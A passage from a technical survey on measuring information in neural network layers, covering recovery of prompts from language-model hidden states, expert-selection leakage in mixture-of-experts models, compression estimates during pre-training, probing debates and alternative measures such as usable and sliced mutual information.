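Von Strauss made this idea precise. If the smallest distance between any two prompts' vectors is m, then any error that moves each vector by less than m/2 leaves all the prompts distinct. For a layer of d neurons, it is therefore almost always safe to round each value in steps of m/√d or less. With 4,096 neurons and a smallest distance of 0.62, this allows steps of just under 0.01. This is a worst-case guarantee, and coarser rounding often causes no collisions, where two prompts end up with the same vector. In tests on 100,000 texts, rounding hidden values to 8 bits caused no collisions, while rounding to 4 bits caused a few, mostly in deeper layers.

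### Recovering the prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues also developed an algorithm, SIPIT, that recovers a prompt from one layer's hidden vectors at all positions. It starts at the first position and runs the model with different candidate tokens until one reproduces the observed vector, using gradients to decide which tokens to try first. It then keeps that token and moves to the next position. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, recovering a 20-token prompt takes at most a million tests, while testing every possible prompt would take about 10⁹⁴.

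SIPIT recovered all 100 test prompts exactly from GPT-2 Small, an older model with 12 layers. Each prompt had 20 tokens, and one in ten consisted of random tokens. Recovery took 28 seconds on average, compared with more than an hour for trying the candidates in random order. It also recovered all 50 ten-token prompts from versions of Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1-8B with weights rounded to 4 bits.

SIPIT requires the vectors at every position, so it only has to recover one new token from each vector. The theorem concerns a harder case, in which the last vector alone identifies the whole prompt. In *Rep2Text*, Zhao, He and colleagues (2025) tried to recover text from that vector. They trained an adapter that passes the vector to a second language model, which writes out the text. This recovered about half the tokens in 16-token Wikipedia passages. With longer passages, the share of recovered tokens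 fell, but the meaning was preserved relatively well. Given the theorem, the missing tokens are probably still encoded in the vector, in a form from which this decoder could not recover them.

Słowikowski and Majewski (2026), in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, studied why recovery fails when it uses a different search from SIPIT's. Like SIPIT, their method works through the positions in order. At each position, it adjusts an artificial embedding by gradient descent until the model's output comes close to the observed vector, then tests the real tokens whose embeddings are nearest. On 10-token web texts in GPT-2 Small, the method recovered 66.9% of the prompts exactly with up to 1,000 steps and 2,000 candidates per position, and 97.5% with up to 2,000 steps and 10,000 candidates.

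Słowikowski and Majewski attribute this improvement mainly to the larger number of candidates, but the extra steps also helped. With the number of candidates fixed at 2,000, exact recovery rose from about 14% at 250 steps to 84% at 2,000 steps. Most failures involved common tokens such as "the", "and" and the comma. These tokens have many close neighbours among the embeddings, so a small error in the search leads to the wrong token. They also occur more often, which by itself produces more failures.

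The hidden vectors did contain the missing information, because SIPIT recovered all 100 prompts on which Słowikowski and Majewski compared the two methods. SIPIT was also about 47 times faster than the more thorough version of their search. Their method does make errors easy to detect, because a correct token reproduces the observed vector almost perfectly, while a wrong one leaves a large mismatch that carries over to later positions. An attacker can therefore tell whether a recovery has succeeded without knowing the original text.

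### Expert choices reveal most of the text

Even a small part of a language model's internal state can reveal the text. In a mixture-of-experts model, each layer contains many subnetworks, called experts, and sends each token's vector to only a few of them. In *Expert Selections in MoE Models Reveal (Almost) as Much as Text*, Nuriyev and Kulp (2026) tried to recover text from a record of which experts the model used. They studied gpt-oss-20b, which has 24 layers and chooses 4 of 32 experts in each layer for each token.

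They trained a transformer on 100 million tokens of web text to predict the tokens from these records. On new passages of 32 tokens, its top prediction was correct for 91.2% of tokens. A simpler network, given the expert choices for only one token at a time, was correct for 63.1%. Part of the difference is probably because language is predictable, so the transformer can use neighbouring tokens to help identify a token when its expert choices alone are not enough.

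A layer that chooses 4 of 32 experts has 35,960 options, so its choice carries at most 15.1 bits, and 24 layers carry at most 363 bits per token. Some choices are more common than others, and Nuriyev and Kulp estimated that the entropies of the 24 layers add up to 206 bits. The joint entropy is lower still because the layers' choices are correlated. But identifying one token from a vocabulary of 201,088 takes at most 17.6 bits.

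The accuracy also limits how much information can be missing. By Fano's inequality, which relates error rates to entropy, an error rate of 8.8% leaves at most about 2 bits of uncertainty per token on average. The hidden vectors determine the expert choices, so by the data processing inequality, the vectors contain at least as much information about the text as the choices do.

Replacing some of the recorded experts with random ones lowered the accuracy but did not prevent recovery. Nuriyev and Kulp did not measure accuracy with records from only some layers, or systematically test much longer passages.

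### Measuring compression during pre-training

Conklin, Hosking and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Is Forgetting*, argue that pre-training, the main stage of training on large amounts of text, is a form of lossy compression. Their X is the current token, or a run of two, three or four tokens that ends with it. Their Y is a run of the same length that starts with the next token. They estimate both Î(X;Z) and Î(Z;Y) with the soft-entropy estimator, which Conklin (2025) introduced in the thesis *Information Structure in Mappings*. It works as follows:

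1. Rescale every hidden vector to length 1, so that only its direction matters.
2. Draw 100 random directions and calculate the cosine of the angle between each of them and the hidden vector. The cosine is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are perpendicular.
3. Divide the cosines by a constant called the temperature, and apply the softmax function. This turns them into 100 positive weights that add up to 1, with the largest weights on the nearest directions.
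4. Average the weights over all token positions in the sample, and calculate the entropy of the result. Divide it by log 100, so that it lies between 0 and 1, and average over the layers. This gives the estimate of H(Z).
5. Repeat step 4 separately for the positions that share each value of X. Average these entropies according to how common each value is, and subtract the result from the estimate of H(Z).

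The temperature makes layers of different widths comparable. In a layer of 4,096 neurons, the cosine with a random direction is typically about 1/64. Dividing it by the temperature, which is about 0.005 for this layer, gives a typical softmax input of about 3. This value would be about the same in a wider or narrower layer.

This estimate can be far below the true mutual information. Suppose two equally common tokens each have their own hidden vector, and there are only two reference directions. If the weights are 0.9 and 0.1 for one token and the reverse for the other, the estimate is 0.53 bits. If the vectors move closer together and the weights become 0.55 and 0.45, the estimate falls to 0.007 bits. The true mutual information is 1 bit in both cases, because the two vectors still differ.

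For each layer, the estimate before rescaling is the mutual information between X and a direction drawn at random according to the weights. The random draw acts like measurement noise. By the data processing inequality, this estimate can't exceed the mutual information between X and the hidden vector in the same sample. It also can't exceed log₂ 100, or 6.6 bits.

### OLMo2 and the effect of model size

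Conklin and colleagues applied the estimator to saved versions of OLMo2 7B, an open 7-billion-parameter model, from different points in its training. They used 10,000 samples of web text with up to 512 tokens each. Early in training, the estimated information about the following tokens rose. Then, as next-token prediction improved more slowly, the estimated information about the current token fell while that about the next token stayed about the same. For runs of three or four tokens, both estimates fell. Conklin and colleagues see this as the two-phase pattern that Tishby and colleagues proposed.

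Using 50 reference directions instead of 100, or text from two other datasets, changed the values but not the overall pattern. This is good evidence that the directions of the hidden vectors became less specific to the current token, though it doesn't show that the model could no longer distinguish tokens. Among the open models that Conklin and colleagues compared, the highest token-level value at the end of training was 0.15, or about 1 bit. But SIPIT recovered every token in its tests on Llama-3.1-8B, whose vocabulary of about 128,000 tokens allows up to 17 bits per token.

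These results are compatible because they describe different quantities. For whole prompts, the true I(X;Z) equals H(X) if every prompt has its own vector, however small the differences between vectors. The soft-entropy estimate averages over layers, does not depend on the lengths of the vectors, and changes very little with small differences in direction. It can therefore fall while the true mutual information stays the same, as binned estimates do when hidden vectors cluster.

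The pattern varied with model size. OLMo2 32B developed much like the 7B model, but the 1B model's estimates fluctuated after the first phase without clear compression. Conklin and colleagues suggest that compressing such complex data may require a minimum number of parameters. However, in Pythia, another family of open models, the 1.4B model showed compression and the 6.9B model did not. Both Pythia models were trained on about 300 billion tokens, compared with 4 trillion for OLMo2 1B. The amount of training data relative to model size may therefore matter as much as size.

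### Are the models close to optimal compression?

Conklin and colleagues also claim that pre-training brings models close to the optimum set by the information bottleneck. They measure this with the ratio Î(Z;Y)/Î(X;Z), which is 1 if all the information a representation holds about the input is also information about the following text. The evidence for this claim is weaker than the evidence for compression, for three reasons.

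The ratio can exceed 1 when X is only a short run of tokens. The limit I(Z;Y) ≤ I(X;Z) assumes that the hidden vector gets all its information about Y through X, but the vector at one position also contains information about earlier tokens. Suppose X is just the current token, a comma that carries no information, and an earlier word determines the next token, Y. A vector that stores only the earlier word then has full information about Y and none about X. Some published estimates for runs of four tokens seem to exceed the limit. Conklin and colleagues attribute this to noise in the estimates, but it could also happen without noise.

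When X is the entire preceding text, the limit holds, but even the best representation may fall well short of it. Suppose X is a fair binary digit and Y equals X 90% of the time. No representation of X can have a ratio above 0.64, because only part of any information about X is also information about Y. Conklin and colleagues acknowledge that their limit is generally looser than the true optimum. They could calculate the optimum only for vocabularies of up to 50,000 tokens, so they used the simpler limit for all models.

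Rare runs of tokens also push the ratio towards 1. If every run of four tokens in the sample occurs only once, both before and after the current position, then each group in step 5 contains a single hidden vector, whether the groups are based on X or on Y. The two estimates are then identical and the ratio is exactly 1, even for a network with random weights. Conklin and colleagues warn that their estimates for runs of four are unreliable, while those for shorter runs level off after about 5,000 samples. But they also report that models come closer to the limit as the runs get longer, and rare runs would produce the same trend.

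The ratio may still be a useful statistic. Across 47 open models, its value for single tokens had a correlation of 0.52 with average performance on six benchmarks. The estimate of I(Z;Y) alone did not correlate significantly with performance. This suggests that better models have hidden vectors whose directions depend less on the current token, relative to the information they carry about the next one. The correlation does not show that those models are close to an optimum.

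### Token identity from layer to layer

Other studies compare the layers of a trained model at a single token position, where attention can make even the true mutual information rise with depth.

Voita, Sennrich and Titov (2019), in *The Bottom-up Evolution of Representations in the Transformer*, estimated how much the vector at a position reveals about the token there. They collected vectors for 5 million occurrences of the 1,000 most common tokens, sorted them into 10,000 clusters and used the cluster number in place of the vector. They compared three transformers with the same architecture but different training tasks:

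- In a model trained to predict the next token, the estimate fell from layer to layer.
- In a translation model, it fell much less.
- In a masked language model, which learns to fill in hidden or altered tokens from the text on both sides, it fell at first and then recovered in the last two layers.

The masked model has to output the token that belongs at each position, so it makes sense for token identity to become prominent again near the last layer. Voita and colleagues concluded that the model regains this information from other positions. But the information may never have been lost. The middle layers add details about context, which may make vectors cluster by context instead of by token, even if each vector still identifies its token.

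The same caution applies to the next-token model. If different prompts have different vectors in every layer, each vector identifies the current token, so the true mutual information with that token can't fall from one layer to the next. The estimate can still fall because the token has less influence on which cluster the vector belongs to.

### Entropy that grows with depth

Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, found an increase instead. They trained autoencoders to convert hidden vectors into patterns of zeros and ones and then reconstruct the vectors. The training penalised high entropy and correlations between bits to make the code economical. They then estimated the entropy of the hidden vectors by adding up the entropies of the individual bits. The estimates were accurate on artificial data with a known number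 of independent random bits.

Cho and colleagues then applied the method to Llama 3.2-1B's hidden states on 262,144 texts, training a separate autoencoder for each layer and token position. The estimated entropy rose with the number of preceding tokens and then levelled off. In deeper layers it was higher and levelled off later. In a deterministic model, H(Z) equals the information that the vector contains about the whole preceding text, so X here is that text, whereas in the token-identity estimates X is a single token. A vector can contain less information about its own token while containing more about the context.

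Cho and colleagues suggest that each layer has a limited bandwidth and discards or distorts information beyond it. That may be true at the resolution of the autoencoder, but it isn't true of the exact vectors if different prompts never produce the same vector. Earlier tokens might change the vector too little for the autoencoder to encode. The estimates also depend on how independent the bits are, because the sum of their entropies exceeds the entropy of the whole pattern if they are correlated. Counting whole patterns wouldn't solve this, because an entropy calculated from counts over 262,144 texts can't exceed 18 bits.

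Longer prompts didn't always raise the estimate. In another test, the prompts contained film reviews labelled by sentiment, followed by a new review to classify. Adding labelled examples lowered the estimated entropy at the position where the model gives its answer. Cho and colleagues interpret this as the removal of information irrelevant to the task. But the estimate would also fall if the vectors clustered more tightly around the possible answers, even if the exact vectors had lost no information.

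### Information about the next token

Chang, Deng and Chen (2025), in *The Generalization Ridge*, estimated I(Z;Y), where Y is the correct next token, in four models they had fine-tuned on specific tasks. They used a kernel-based measure like the one Wickstrøm and colleagues applied to image classifiers. The estimates peaked in the upper-middle layers and then fell. Chang and colleagues concluded that the middle layers hold the information that generalises best, while the last layers memorise the training data.

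One of Chang and colleagues' tasks shows a problem with this conclusion. GPT-2 Small had to continue sequences in which each number is the previous one plus a fixed step, wrapping around to zero at 13. They also tested it on sequences that wrapped around at other numbers. They measured each layer's accuracy by making the model answer directly from that layer's vector.

| Layer | Î(Z;Y) | Accuracy, wrapping at 13 | Accuracy, wrapping at other numbers |
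|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.188 | 0.2% | 35.4% |
| 10 | 0.272 | 53.4% | 56.9% |
| 11 | 0.248 | 79.2% | 52.7% |
| 12 | 0.019 | 93.2% | 50.0% |

From layer 10 to layer 12, the estimate fell by 93%, while accuracy on the other sequences fell only from 56.9% to 50.0%. On sequences like those in training, the last layer gave the right answer 93.2% of the time. With 13 equally likely answers, Fano's inequality implies that this layer holds at least 3.1 bits of information about the answer, more than 100 times the estimate. The estimate may be so low because the layer's vectors point in such similar directions that the kernel hardly distinguishes them. The fall in the estimate therefore doesn't show a loss of information about the next token, though the accuracies suggest that the last layers are specialised for the training task.

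Ustaomeroglu, Askin and colleagues (2025), in *Internal Planning in Language Models*, found the highest mutual information in the last layers of an eight-layer model trained on web text. They used an autoencoder to assign a code number to each block of 16 positions in a layer. Their Y was a similar code for the vector from which the model makes its prediction (the final layer's vector at the last position), rather than the correct next token. A high value near the end is unsurprising because the last layer's most recent block contains that vector.

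Ustaomeroglu and colleagues caution against interpreting the absolute values of their estimates, which depend on the number of available codes and on the details the codes leave out. They therefore compare only values from the same experiment. In their experiment, recent positions were the most informative about the model's prediction, but earlier positions and lower layers still carried some information.

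## Is the retained information in a form that can be used?

I(X;Z) does not measure whether the retained information is usable, because a layer can retain every detail of its input in a form that no practical decoder could read. Researchers have to choose a decoder to measure usable information, so the result depends on the decoder as well as the layer.

Suppose a layer encrypts every photograph with the same secret key. Different photographs have different encrypted versions, so the map is invertible and I(X;Z) equals H(X), just as it would if the layer copied the photographs unchanged. But a classifier trained on the encrypted versions would probably do no better than chance on new photographs. I(X;Z) also doesn't show which features the layer retains. A layer with 3 bits of information about a photograph might retain the species of an animal or the colour of the grass.

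### Usable information

The conditional entropy H(Y|Z) is the lowest average loss that any decoder could achieve when predicting Y from Z, where the loss is the negative log of the probability that the decoder gives to the correct answer. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, consider only decoders from a limited family V, such as all linear classifiers. They define H_V(Y|Z) as the lowest value of E[−log f(Y|Z)] for any decoder f in V, and H_V(Y) as the lowest value for decoders in V that ignore Z. The usable information is the difference:

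I_V(Z→Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y|Z).

The family V of decoders has to include ones that ignore Z, so the usable information is never negative. If V contains every possible decoder, the usable information equals I(Z;Y). If V contains only linear predictions of a number Y, with Gaussian errors of fixed variance, the usable information is proportional to R², the fraction of Y's variance that the best linear prediction explains.

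A small example shows how usable information can rise with depth. Suppose the input is two independent binary digits, A and B, each equally likely to be 0 or 1. The label Y is their exclusive-or, which is 1 if the digits differ and 0 if they are equal. A linear decoder computes a weighted sum of the digits plus a constant, and a sigmoid turns the result into a probability. The best linear decoder gives both digits zero weight and assigns each label a probability of 1/2, for a loss of 1 bit. Some linear decoders classify three of the four inputs correctly, but their loss on the fourth raises their average loss above 1 bit.

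Now suppose a hidden layer has two ReLU neurons, with outputs max(0, A + B) and max(0, A + B − 1). Subtracting twice the second output from the first gives Y, so a linear decoder can bring its loss as close to zero as we like.

| Representation | I(X;Z) | I(Z;Y) | Usable by a linear decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input digits | 2 bits | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| Hidden layer | 1.5 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |

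The usable information rises even though I(X;Z) falls. I(X;Z) falls because the hidden layer maps the inputs 01 and 10 to the same vector, but in doing so the layer has done a calculation that no linear decoder could do. The data processing inequality still holds for I(X;Z) and I(Z;Y), but it does not apply to usable information.

Usable information also depends on which variable is predicted from which, whereas mutual information is the same in both directions. Xu and colleagues give the example of functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert, which are the basis of modern cryptography. A decoder with limited computing power can predict the output of such a function from its input, but not the input from the output.

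Usable information is also easier to estimate than mutual information. Xu and colleagues proved that for a family of decoders with limited complexity, the estimation error typically shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of samples. Their bound for linear decoders depends on the lengths of the vectors but not directly on the number of neurons. A more flexible family can extract more information, but it usually needs more data to avoid overfitting.

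### Reconstruction loss as a lower bound

A decoder that reconstructs the input from a layer gives a lower bound on I(X;Z). If the decoder gives the input x a probability q(x|z) when the layer's output is z, then

I(X;Z) ≥ H(X) − E[−log q(X|Z)].

The last term is the decoder's reconstruction loss. It equals H(X|Z) plus a nonnegative penalty for the difference between the decoder's probabilities and the true ones. *On Variational Bounds of Mutual Information* (2019) traces the bound to Barber and Agakov in 2003.

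Layer 1 of the eight-input network retains all 3 bits of information about the input, but the bound for this layer depends on the decoder. A decoder that always gives the correct input a probability of 1 has no loss, so the bound is 3 bits. A weaker decoder that always gives it a probability of 1/2 has a loss of 1 bit, so the bound is 2 bits. A decoder that ignores the layer and gives every input a probability of 1/8 has a loss of 3 bits, so the bound is zero.

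If the input is a single Gaussian number, the bound can also be written in terms of R², the fraction of its variance that the decoder recovers:

I(X;Z) ≥ ½ log(1/(1 − R²)).

An R² of 0.75 guarantees at least 1 bit, and an R² of 0.99 guarantees at least 3.3 bits.

For photographs, H(X) is usually unknown, so researchers can't calculate the bound. They can still compare layers, because H(X) is the same for every layer, so the difference between two layers' bounds equals the difference in their losses. But if the decoder is closer to the ideal for one layer than for the other, that difference is not the difference in mutual information.

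Darlow and Storkey (2020), in *What Information Does a ResNet Compress?*, applied this bound to a 21-layer image classifier. Their decoder was PixelCNN++, a network they trained to reconstruct images one pixel at a time from the classifier's hidden vectors. They divided 270,000 small colour photographs into three equal parts, one to train the classifier, one to train the decoders and one to measure the loss. The bound rose for the first 5 to 10 epochs and then fell by 267 nats in the second of the four layers they measured, 120 nats in the third and 67 nats in the fourth.

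Darlow and Storkey describe the fall as compression, but the true I(X;Z) probably did not change, because the classifier was deterministic and used leaky ReLU. They acknowledge that their method essentially estimates usable information, here what PixelCNN++ can use to reconstruct the image. Unfinished training may also account for some of the differences, since the decoders were still improving after 250 epochs, which took about 15 days on one graphics processor.

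The bound also fell in a network trained to reproduce its own input, a task for which every detail is relevant. Darlow and Storkey suggest that this network lost some information in exchange for a representation that was easier to decode.

They also used the decoders to generate images from the hidden vectors, to show what kind of information each layer retained. The third layer had a higher bound before training than after, but images generated from the untrained layer were poor renditions of their classes. Images generated from the trained layer showed, for example, a recognisable horse against backgrounds of varying colour. The second layer had the largest loss in nats, but the generated images changed mainly in overall hue. The size of a loss in nats therefore doesn't indicate how much it matters for the task.

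### Should probes be simple or strong?

A probe is a decoder that researchers train to predict some property Y from a network's hidden vectors. In language models, Y is often grammatical, such as whether a word is a noun or a verb. Researchers disagree about how powerful a probe should be.

The argument for simple probes is that a powerful one may learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang test for this in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019) with a control task, which gives each distinct word a random label that stays the same wherever the word occurs. A probe can learn these labels only by memorising them. The probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the control task. In their part-of-speech experiments, linear probes were about as accurate as small neural networks but more selective.

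*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (Pimentel, Valvoda et al., 2020) argues for using the strongest probe available when the aim is to estimate mutual information. A probe's loss gives a lower bound on I(Z;Y), for the same reason that reconstruction loss gives one on I(X;Z), and a better probe gives a tighter bound. On this view, there is no difference between the probe learning the task and the representation containing the information.

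Pimentel and colleagues assume that every sentence has its own hidden vectors, and the results on prompt recovery in the previous section support a similar assumption for decoder-only models. If this holds, the vectors contain exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, so a perfect probe would measure a property of the language rather than the model. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers need a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

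Their experiments also show that even strong probes can miss information. They compared vectors from the language model BERT with simpler vectors that identify each word but ignore its context. Since BERT's vectors also identify the word, they can't contain less information about the word's part of speech. But the estimates of this information were higher for BERT in only five of eleven languages. In the other six, the probes found no additional information from context.

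Control tasks have a weakness too. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) tested a probe that was 74.5% accurate on random part-of-speech labels, only 19.8 percentage points below its accuracy on the real ones. By Hewitt and Liang's measure, it was the least selective probe in the comparison, although the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The paper questions the assumption that a representation can't contain information about random labels. If a vector identifies a word, it also determines that word's random label, so high accuracy on the control task can come partly from information in the representation.

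Much of the dispute comes from using "information" for two quantities. A strong probe estimates I(Z;Y), while a probe from a stated, limited family estimates usable information. *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing* (2021) proposes another way to account for ease of extraction, by limiting how much data the probe has. This measure can also rise when a layer processes its input.

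Control tasks remain useful for ruling out specific shortcuts. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict which hidden states from a language model's step-by-step reasoning will help when researchers insert them into another run. Earlier states succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting a state's position. To test for this, the paper trained control probes on the real labels shuffled among states at the same position. All 50 real probes did better than their controls, which indicates that they detected more than position but does not show that the model uses the same information.

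### Recovering each layer's own input

Spiridonov, Rahmansetayesh and Baldi (2026), in *Layer-Wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks*, applied linear decoders to nine convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. A convolutional layer applies its filters to one small patch of its input at a time. For each layer, the researchers trained a decoder to reconstruct each input patch from the filters' outputs for that patch, using patches from 40,000 images for training and another 8,000 for testing. The score is R², the fraction of the patches' variance that the decoder recovers.

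Among layers whose filters span more than one position, the first scored close to 1.0 and the last 0.1 to 0.4 in seven of the nine networks. The score fell less in MobileNetV2, from 0.99 to 0.66. In EfficientNet-B0, it rose from 0.49 in the second-to-last of these layers to 0.79 in the last.

The scores measure how well a decoder can recover a layer's own input, not the original image. A late layer can score 1.0 even if earlier layers have discarded most of the image, because the decoder only has to reconstruct what reached that layer. The rise in EfficientNet-B0's scores therefore doesn't mean the network regained information about the image.

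A low score doesn't prove that the whole layer loses information either. Suppose a layer has 128 input channels and 128 output channels, and its filters cover 3 by 3 positions. Each input patch contains 1,152 numbers, but the output at one position has only 128. Because the patches overlap, outputs at neighbouring positions contain further information about the same numbers, but the decoder doesn't receive those outputs.

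A layer's effective compression predicted its score more consistently than its depth did. Spiridonov and colleagues define effective compression as the number of independent directions needed to account for 98% of the variance in the input patches, divided by the number of output channels. It differs from the nominal compression, 1,152/128 = 9 in the example above, because the numbers in a patch are often correlated. The table shows four ResNet50 layers with these dimensions.

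| Layer | Nominal compression | Effective compression | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 6.9 | 0.52 |
| 2 | 9 | 3.5 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 9 | 6.8 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 9 | 7.6 | 0.38 |

Layer 2 scores higher than the others because its input varies in fewer directions. Across the networks with enough layers to analyse, the rank correlation between effective compression and the score ranged from −0.55 to −0.91. Depth correlated more strongly with the score in VGG16 (−0.97), but not significantly in ResNet50 or MobileNetV2, where layers of different types alternate.

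Spiridonov and colleagues also replaced each layer's trained weights with random ones but kept the same input patches. Averaged over layers, the trained weights scored lower than random weights in 10 of 13 networks, a set that included four trained on CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100. The average difference ranged from −0.103 in AlexNet to +0.039 in a ResNet18. In several networks it was smaller than 0.01, which they consider too small to separate from the effect of decoder choice. Most of the fall with depth therefore seems to come from the layers' shapes and inputs, not from how training arranged the weights within each layer.

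But an average near zero can hide large differences. In SqueezeNet, trained weights raised the score by an average of 0.167 in layers that reduce the number of channels and lowered it by an average of 0.130 in layers whose filters span several positions. Spiridonov and colleagues also copied single properties of the trained weights into random ones. Copying the directions to which a layer responds raised the score in 11 of the 13 networks, while copying the relative strengths of its responses lowered it in all 13, so the two effects can partly cancel.

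These scores are lower bounds on what a better decoder could recover. Before testing larger decoders, Spiridonov and colleagues set a target that the score should stop improving in at least 80% of cases, but it stopped in only 63%. The comparison with random weights was more stable, with the same sign for the linear decoder and the largest one in 18 of 20 cases.

R² can also rank layers differently from mutual information, because it gives more weight to the parts of the input that vary most. Suppose an input has eleven independent Gaussian components, one with a variance of 90 and ten with a variance of 1. A layer that passes on only the large component, with noise of variance 0.01, has an R² of about 0.9 and carries 6.6 bits. A layer that passes on only the ten small components, with the same noise in each, has an R² of about 0.1 but carries 33 bits. Spiridonov and colleagues found such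 reversals in Gaussian models of real ResNet18 layers, where trained filters sometimes had higher scores than random ones but lower mutual information.

A low score is also weak evidence about how useful a layer is for the task. Spiridonov and colleagues cite Alain and Bengio, who found that linear classifiers predict the class label better from deeper layers of convolutional networks. As depth increases, a linear decoder can thus recover less of the input but more about the label.

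### Sliced mutual information

Goldfeld and Greenewald (2021), in *Sliced Mutual Information*, propose a measure that does not require training a decoder. Sliced mutual information projects X and Z onto separate random directions, reducing each to a single number, and averages the mutual information between the two numbers over all pairs of directions. It is zero only if X and Z are independent, and it never exceeds I(X;Z). Because it involves only pairs of numbers, it takes far fewer samples to estimate than I(X;Z) when X and Z are high-dimensional.

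Processing can raise sliced mutual information by making the relevant part of a vector more prominent. Suppose Z has two independent Gaussian components with the same variance, and Y equals the first. A random projection mixes the two, so the second component acts as noise. If the next layer multiplies the second component by a factor a between 0 and 1, the sliced mutual information between the layer and Y is log₂(1 + 1/a) bits. It is 1 bit before the change (a = 1) and 3.5 bits when a = 0.1. The true mutual information is infinite in both cases, because the first component equals Y.

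Goldfeld and Greenewald also tested pairs of MNIST images that both showed a 0 or both showed a 1. The two images share at most 1 bit of information, namely which digit they show. After a random linear map, the sliced mutual information between the images was 0.075 bits. Training the map to maximise the sliced mutual information raised it to 0.68 bits.

These examples suggest that sliced mutual information measures how easy information is to extract, but Semenenko, Butakov and colleagues (2025), in *Curse of Slicing*, show that it does not always do so. They argue that the measure favours redundancy, the repetition of the same information across many components. In one test, they rescaled five strongly correlated numbers in two ways before adding noise. The rescaling that removed the correlations gave higher mutual information than the one that kept them (7.48 nats against 3.04), but lower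 sliced mutual information (0.17 against 1.82).

Sliced mutual information also depends on the number of dimensions. Suppose X and Z each have d independent Gaussian components, and each component of Z is correlated with the matching component of X. As the correlations approach 1, the mutual information goes to infinity, but the sliced value stays below 3/(d − 1) nats, which is about 0.03 nats for 100 components. Semenenko and colleagues warn that a difference between layers can therefore come from their widths or from redundancy. *InfoAtlas* (2026) adds that projections can dilute nonlinear relationships, such as when two vectors have only their length in common. Sliced mutual information is useful for testing whether two variables are related at all, but a rise from one layer to the next does not by itself show that information has become easier to use.

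### How far can the input change?

Another approach asks how much noise one can add to an input before a layer's output changes noticeably. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Layerwise Information Discarding of Neural Networks*, add independent Gaussian noise to every pixel of one image, with a separate standard deviation σᵢ for pixel i. They then make the noise as large as possible while keeping the average squared change in the layer's output at a small fixed value. The measure of discarded information is the entropy of the noise:

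Σᵢ (log σᵢ + ½ log 2πe).

A pixel that can vary widely with little effect on the layer adds a lot to the sum. To compare layers, Ma and colleagues set the permitted change in proportion to how much each layer's output changes when every pixel receives the same small amount of noise.

For example, suppose a neuron outputs x₁ + 0.1x₂, and the permitted average squared change is 0.02. The entropy is highest when each pixel causes half the change, so σ₁ is 0.1 and σ₂ is 1. The entropy is log 10 ≈ 2.3 nats higher for the second pixel than for the first, which indicates that the neuron discards more information about the second pixel.

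A map of the result shows which regions of the image a layer ignores. Ma and colleagues also compare the average entropy in the background with that in the object, since a good classifier should discard more of the background. A second version of their method passes the layer's output through a decoder and measures the entropy of the reconstructed image. This version accounts for cases where a layer ignores a pixel but a decoder can infer its value from its neighbours.

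Ma and colleagues describe their measures as related to I(X;Z), but restricted to small changes around one input. The measures do not show whether two very different images produce the same hidden vector. They can also understate how much information a neuron discards, because they add noise to each pixel independently. If a neuron outputs x₁ + x₂, raising one pixel and lowering the other by the same amount has no effect, however large the change, but independent noise does not coordinate the changes in the two pixels this way.

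Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2022) used the same idea in *Quantifying the Knowledge in a DNN to Explain Knowledge Distillation for Classification* to study distillation, in which a student network learns to imitate a teacher network. They counted "knowledge points", the parts of an input about which a network discards much less information than about the rest. They report that distilled networks had more knowledge points than networks trained from scratch, learned them closer together in time, and lost fewer of them during training. On a dataset of bird photographs, networks with a larger share of their knowledge points on the bird tended to be more accurate. This makes the measure more informative about the task than a total in bits, but someone has to mark where the bird is.

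A related method adds noise to the input while preserving the network's prediction instead of a layer's whole output. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2021) finds which features in a deep layer matter for the prediction, then learns a mask that lets through only the corresponding parts of the input. The mask shows which parts the prediction depends on, and can hide details that the layer retains but the prediction does not need.
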